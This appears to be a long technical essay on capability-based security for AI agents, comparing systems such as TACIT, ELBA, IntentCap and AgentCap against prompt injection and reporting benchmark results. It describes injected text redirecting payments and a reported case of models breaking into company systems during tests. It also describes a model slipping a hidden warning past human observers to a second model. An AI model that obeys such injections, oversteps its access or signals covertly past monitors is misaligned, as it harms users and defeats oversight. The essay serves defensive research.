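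The demonstration shows that these steps can work together. It included no measurements of how often agents finish their tasks under such limits, how many requests users have to answer, or whether users notice a bad program when they review one. In March 2026 Miller still described the Familiar as "in progress".

Its makers can point to Endo's use in production. Agoric uses the framework for a blockchain, where many computers have to run the same program and reach the same result. That is good evidence that Endo can run real software, but it isn't evidence of how people grant access to agents. It doesn't cover all of the code, because the Familiar saves its state between sessions by a different method from Agoric's. The evidence also comes from insiders, since Kowal, like Miller, is on Agoric's team.

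Starting an agent with almost nothing does guard against one mistake that has already caused harm. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The assessment concentrates on the models' reckless behaviour and does not use the 2005 paper's terms, but in those terms the models also had excess authority, because nobody meant to give them internet access and the tests did not need it. An agent in the Familiar would have no connection until someone passed it one, though a person could do that by mistake too.

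### When agents share what they hold

The demonstration follows one agent, but Kowal has also commented on systems with several. In a discussion that zmanian started on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Kowal wrote that once anyone has a capability, nothing stops it from spreading, and that agents with no reputation to worry about may spread it widely. Kowal therefore advises designers to assume that all the agents are in contact and share everything they receive.

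This follows from the rules for acquiring references, which let an object pass any reference it holds to any object it can reach. Forbidding agents to pass on references would achieve little, because an agent that holds a directory could still relay the files' contents to one that doesn't, as long as a path exists between them. Kowal therefore says that the job becomes managing the agents' introductions.

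Ignoring this can greatly increase the expected loss. In the earlier example, three programs each had a 2% chance of corruption and access to one asset worth 10, so the expected loss was 0.6. If three agents replace them, each holding a different asset but doing whatever the others ask, then each can reach all three assets. The expected loss rises to 3 × 0.02 × 30 = 1.8, the same as if each agent had direct access to all three.

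Kowal's remedy is to build in revocation from the start. The user keeps the real reference and gives the agent a caretaker that forwards requests. If the agent passes the caretaker to ten others, all eleven depend on it, and the user can cut them all off by disabling it. Miller describes a finer-grained version as the usual default in interfaces of this type. Each act of sharing can be undone separately, which also cuts off everyone who received access through it. Karp warns that caretakers use memory, reduce speed and add points of failure.

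Revoking a reference also can't take back what an agent has already read, and monitoring the agent's messages may not reveal that it is passing the information on. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which a model had bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to disclose. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers didn't understand the remark, but a second model inferred the warning.

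### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking agents one by one can't guarantee the safety of a group. Suppose agent A can read the payroll and agent B can send email outside the company, and the company wants to prevent a leak of the payroll. One rule describes the danger:

{read payroll, send email outside} → leak payroll

We can find what an agent can bring about by starting with its abilities, adding the result of every rule whose conditions are all met, and repeating until nothing new appears. Suppose a rule with two conditions produces a forbidden result, and agents A and B each meet a different one. Each agent is safe alone because the rule doesn't apply, but together they meet both conditions and the forbidden result follows.

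The proof needs only two abilities, one forbidden result, and a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, the pair could reach only what A or B could reach alone, and checking each separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The newer part is a way to check a group against a list of *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe combinations of abilities that become safe if any one ability is removed. The two abilities in the payroll example form one such set. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include one of these sets. Compiling the list can take an impractical amount of computing for large systems, but checking a group against it is quick.

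Spera also looked at 900 recorded or planned tasks from two public collections, in which software agents use several tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more earlier results together, so rules with several conditions are common in such work. Spera notes that this doesn't show any safety incident. An automatic method identified many of the cases, and checks against two further collections had not yet been done.

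In Spera's paper, a "capability" is an ability to do something, such as recognising speech or querying a database, not an access right. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion noticed the double meaning and suggested that the two ideas are the same. They are close, since an agent's references determine much of what it can do. But an agent can translate a letter without holding any references, and two agents with identical references can differ greatly in skill.

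The theorem also assumes that the agents pool their abilities. In an object-capability system, they can do so only if a path connects them. If A and B have no common contact, the payroll data can't pass between them. If they have to work together, the designer can connect them through an object that, for instance, passes on only totals. The user is also a possible path, and may paste A's report into a message to B without thinking.

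Spera's check also depends on someone writing down the rules, which may be feasible for a fixed set of tools. But agents that write their own programs can combine tools in ways nobody has listed, and a missing rule makes a dangerous combination look safe.

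## AI agents whose code is checked before it runs

An agent in the Endo Familiar can write its own programs, and Kowal's plan relies on the user to review them. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a compiler for this review instead. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes each action as a short program in Scala, which Odersky designed. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of the program can use and rejects the program if any piece can use one it wasn't granted.

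TACIT uses capabilities in the object-capability sense. Its developers cite Miller's thesis, the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, and a 2005 paper on E by Miller, Tribble and Shapiro, but not "The Structure of Authority". Any influence from it was therefore indirect, most likely through the thesis.

### A secret that code can use but not reveal

A type tells the compiler what kind of value something is, such as text or a number. In the version of Scala that TACIT uses, a type also lists the capabilities the value can use. A function with an empty list is *pure*, which means it can calculate but can't write a file, send a message or affect anything else outside itself.

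Suppose a program holds a capability `f` for writing to a file, and reads a secret:

```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")

secret.map(text => text.length)     // the compiler accepts this
secret.map(text => f.write(text))   // the compiler rejects this
```

`readClassified` returns the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` operation applies a function to the text and puts the result in a new wrapper, but it accepts only pure functions, which hold no capabilities. Measuring the text's length is allowed because it needs no capability. If the function tries to write to the file, it needs `f`, so `f` appears in its type and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. Nobody has to list the permitted calculations beforehand, because `map` accepts any pure function.

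If the program prints the wrapper, the user sees the secret, but the model running the agent sees only asterisks. The program can also send the wrapper to a second model that the user trusts, for example to summarise a confidential report, and the answer comes back wrapped.

The types also limit how long a program can use a capability. A program can open a directory for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would keep the access after the block ends. But the program names the directory as text and opens it using a general input-output capability it already has, just as `cp` takes file names as text and opens the files with permissions it already has. The type doesn't restrict which directories the program may name, so another part of the set-up has to restrict them.

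TACIT departs from the classical object-capability model by allowing *global* capabilities, which code can use without anyone passing them to it. In the classical model, a single global capability could connect every object to every other. In TACIT, a function that writes to a global `Console` has `Console` in its type, so it still can't be passed to `map`. Programmers no longer have to pass each capability by hand from the start of a program to the place that needs it. But to know what a function can reach, a reader has to check its type as well as what it received. And where a type allows any capability, the code can use every global one, so whoever sets up the agent's environment still has to keep that environment small.

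### What the trials found

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 *prompt injections*, which are texts placed in what a model reads to get it to follow them as instructions. They also tested 11 malicious requests from the user, some asking openly for secrets and others relying on a false identity. This made 131 trials for each model with the wrapper and 131 without it.

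| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without | Tasks done, with wrapper | Tasks done, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. A correct compiler makes these leaks impossible whatever the model does, so the perfect scores are less surprising than they look. The trials mainly tested whether the implementation had flaws that allowed leaks, using attacks its own developers had chosen. The higher completion rates may only reflect how the trials were set up, since Claude without the wrapper often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

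The team also tested TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents face prompt injections while handling banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. Only one attack in total was counted as successful, out of 963 on each of two models. In that case the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation of another. Odersky and colleagues describe the share of tasks completed as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data while the agent's program runs. That overstates TACIT's results with o4-mini-high, which completed fewer tasks than with CaMeL in all four areas, including 53% against 81% in office work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with TACIT on travel and about as well or somewhat worse in the other areas.

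Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did calling tools in the usual way. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models each did slightly better with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, and the compiler returned fewer than 8% of each model's programs for correction. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls, a difference of five problems.

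These guarantees depend on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled programs and, where the agent uses one, the trusted second model. The compiler feature that tracks capabilities is still experimental. Researchers have proved the underlying type system sound, but not yet the complete restricted language that the agents write. Library programmers can also exempt their own code from the checks if they vouch for it.

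Odersky and colleagues exclude wrong answers and timing leaks from their guarantee. In a timing leak, a program reveals something about a secret by how long it runs. The compiler also can't control what an external program does when an agent starts one. The main protection is then a list of permitted commands, and the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

### Why the right references are not enough

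The wrapper keeps secrets from an agent that doesn't need to read them. But an agent often has to read a stranger's text while holding capabilities that the stranger lacks. Suppose an agent can read its user's mail and make payments, and a stranger emails a request for payment to a new account. The agent holds both capabilities legitimately, yet the stranger's text may determine where the money goes. TACIT keeps the agent within the capabilities it has, but its developers say that it doesn't stop such text from influencing an agent that reads it.

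This is a confused-deputy attack that capabilities don't prevent. The proof that Koepe mentions comes from Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, who needed only a very small programming language for it. By their definition, a program is free of these attacks if at least one of the following holds for every protected location:

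- nothing the attacker does can change the value that ends up there;
- the attacker could have written that value there directly.

Hardy's solution works because the dangerous reference would have to come from the user. But suppose a trusted program already holds a reference to a protected `record`, and an attacker can write to `form` and `flag` but not to `record`. The program might contain either of these lines:

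```
record := form
if flag then record := 41 else record := 42
```

The first line lets the attacker choose what goes into the record, and the second lets the attacker choose between two values that the program supplies. Neither line needs a reference from the attacker, so a rule about references doesn't forbid either one.

Rajani and colleagues also found that capabilities prevent every such attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a protected location that the attacker can't write to. They consider this condition so strong that it makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. An agent that met it could make only those changes for its user that an attacker could already make alone.

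*Information-flow tracking* closes the gap by labelling each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and checking the label before the value is written to a protected location. A system that tracks only copying stops the first line, because the value from `form` has the attacker's label, but misses the second, because 41 and 42 come from the trusted program. Full tracking also treats the condition that decided which value to write as an influence on that value. Rajani and colleagues proved that this prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language, but it also blocks harmless programs in which less trusted data affects a protected value. Programmers have to exempt the cases where they want outside influence, as when the size of a customer's file determines the bill.

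Language models make this tracking more burdensome. Anything a model has read may affect what it does next, so once the model has read one email from a stranger, a cautious system has to treat all the model's later actions as influenced by that stranger. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tried to limit this problem in *Language-Based Agent Control* with ELBA, a system similar to TACIT that uses Haskell and full information-flow labels. In ELBA, a helper agent can read the untrusted text and return a sealed answer, which the main agent can pass on without reading.

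ELBA's developers tested four models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, running 735 trials per model in which they forced the helper agents to obey planted instructions. With the labels on, every attack failed, after the developers checked by hand 29 runs that the benchmark had scored wrongly. With the labels off, up to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. But the labels blocked legitimate work too. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 of the 735 tasks with them and 523 without.

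Common agent software lacks even a simpler check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, and found that all three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list of allowed accounts.

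The agent in that demonstration is in the same position as `cp`. It has a general right to change where payouts go, and it receives the account number as text. If it had held a reference to one approved account and had no way to name any other, the text could not have redirected the payouts, but somebody would have had to know which account to give it.

### What a sentence leaves out

"The Structure of Authority" assumes that a request shows how much authority is adequate. Doug's double-click on killer.xls does, because it picks out one file, but a request made in a sentence may not. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can declare the permissions it needs, whereas a person or program has to predict an agent's permissions from the user's sentence alone.

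In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The request names the issue, so the agent only needs to open that page and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. If the page shows that the issue depends on another, a helpful agent would read both, although the user never mentioned the second. Polaris had the same difficulty with linked spreadsheets. Starting afresh for each request would be safe but would lose what the agent had learned. Extending the agent's permissions would mean deciding on them after it has read untrusted text.

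*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user who tells an agent to read the user's emails and do the tasks in them, which lets the senders choose the tasks. The paper's system analyses a tool's code and gives its sandboxes a new policy for each call. In all three test scenarios, it allowed the intended action and blocked the harmful one, which neither a fixed sandbox nor the code analysis alone did. But the prototype relied on an "oracle" to supply the right policy. The tests therefore support enforcing a separate policy for each call, but don't show how to determine what that policy should be.

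A model can try to write the policy from the request, but that policy can grant too little authority as well as too much. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy as the agent works. On AgentDojo without attacks, they found that GPT-4o completed 68% of tasks under Progent and 78% under policies they had written by hand. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had foreseen from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls.

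### Letting a model propose and a program decide

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, use a model to propose grants but not to approve them. In one of their examples, a user selects two PDF files and asks an agent to put their tables into spreadsheets and open one issue in a named software repository. Their system, IntentCap, handles the issue like this:

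1. It records the files and the repository that the user specified. The agent can't get more than this.
2. A model proposes a *lease*, a short-lived grant to create one issue in that repository.
3. A fixed program checks where each part of the lease came from. The PDFs may supply text for the issue, but only the user may supply the repository.
4. The agent creates the issue, and the lease expires.

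If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the checker finds no match in the user's request and rejects the code. The same check catches an accidental mistake by the agent, such as reading a table heading as the repository's name.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model must not set its own limits, because an injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the limits too. IntentCap mostly avoids this problem because its model can only narrow what the user allowed. A corrupted model could still choose the wrong repository if the user had named two.

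Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. IntentCap distinguishes the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the data the agent encounters as it works. When its developers treated all of these as one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. The replays are good evidence for the rules, but they don't show how a live agent would fare against someone trying to defeat those rules, which Zheng and colleagues leave for later work.

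IntentCap doesn't guess what a vague request means. For example, if the user names no repository, IntentCap has no destination to grant, so the user has to choose one. The PowerBox handled files similarly.

AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, deals with correct grants that an attacker can misuse. Permission to make one payment is right when a user wants to pay a bill, but injected text may supply the recipient. AgentCap therefore rejects a protected value, such as the recipient, if it comes only from untrusted text. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of attacks:

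| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to change what the agent wrote in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy left a value unprotected or failed to mark a source as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao consulted the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote each AgentDojo policy, although they made no changes after the tests began. Someone writing a policy for an agent that takes any request would not have such descriptions.

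A value's origin also doesn't settle whether the user wants it used. If the user says "pay the attached bill", the account number may appear only in the bill. A policy based only on origin must then either allow payments on forged bills or block payments on real ones.

### Whether the separate layer has come back

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro objected to allocating access rights separately from the system's design and before anyone knows the request. TACIT and the three checkers all rely on a program outside the agent's model to approve the agent's actions, but they differ in how much they leave to decide when the request arrives.

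| System | Fixed beforehand | Decided for the task or call |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | Permitted tools, accounts and amounts | Only whether a call fits the list |
| AgentCap | Which values need a trusted source, and which permissions an agent may combine | A short-lived permission for the call |
| IntentCap | Which source may supply which part of a grant | The files and destinations the user chose, and a lease within those limits |
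| TACIT | The language rules and the library | The files and tools in the agent's environment |

ScopeGate is closest to the policies that "The Structure of Authority" criticises. Its list works for a shop with one payout account, but not for a person who pays someone new each week. AgentCap's policy is also separate and written in advance, but the argument from knowledge is weaker against it because the rule "The recipient must come from a trusted source" covers recipients nobody has thought of yet, just as the rule about the mint covered every future payment.

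IntentCap is closer to the paper's proposal, because the user's own choices set the limits of the grant. But the tool still receives the repository's name as text, so the checker has to interpret that name exactly as the tool will. A guard in front of `cp` would face the same problem. A tool may also do more than its description mentions. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file and quietly sends usage statistics over the network, which a check on the file's name would not reveal. IntentCap can have the operating system restrict a tool's network access, but someone has to know which connections the tool needs.

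In the TACIT example that most resembles `cat`, the agent must compare confidential contracts and write a summary. Its environment contains one document database and one output file, and the program uses these directly instead of looking them up by name. Odersky and colleagues expect a person to review each environment before the agent starts, so this approach works best when someone already knows which documents the task needs.
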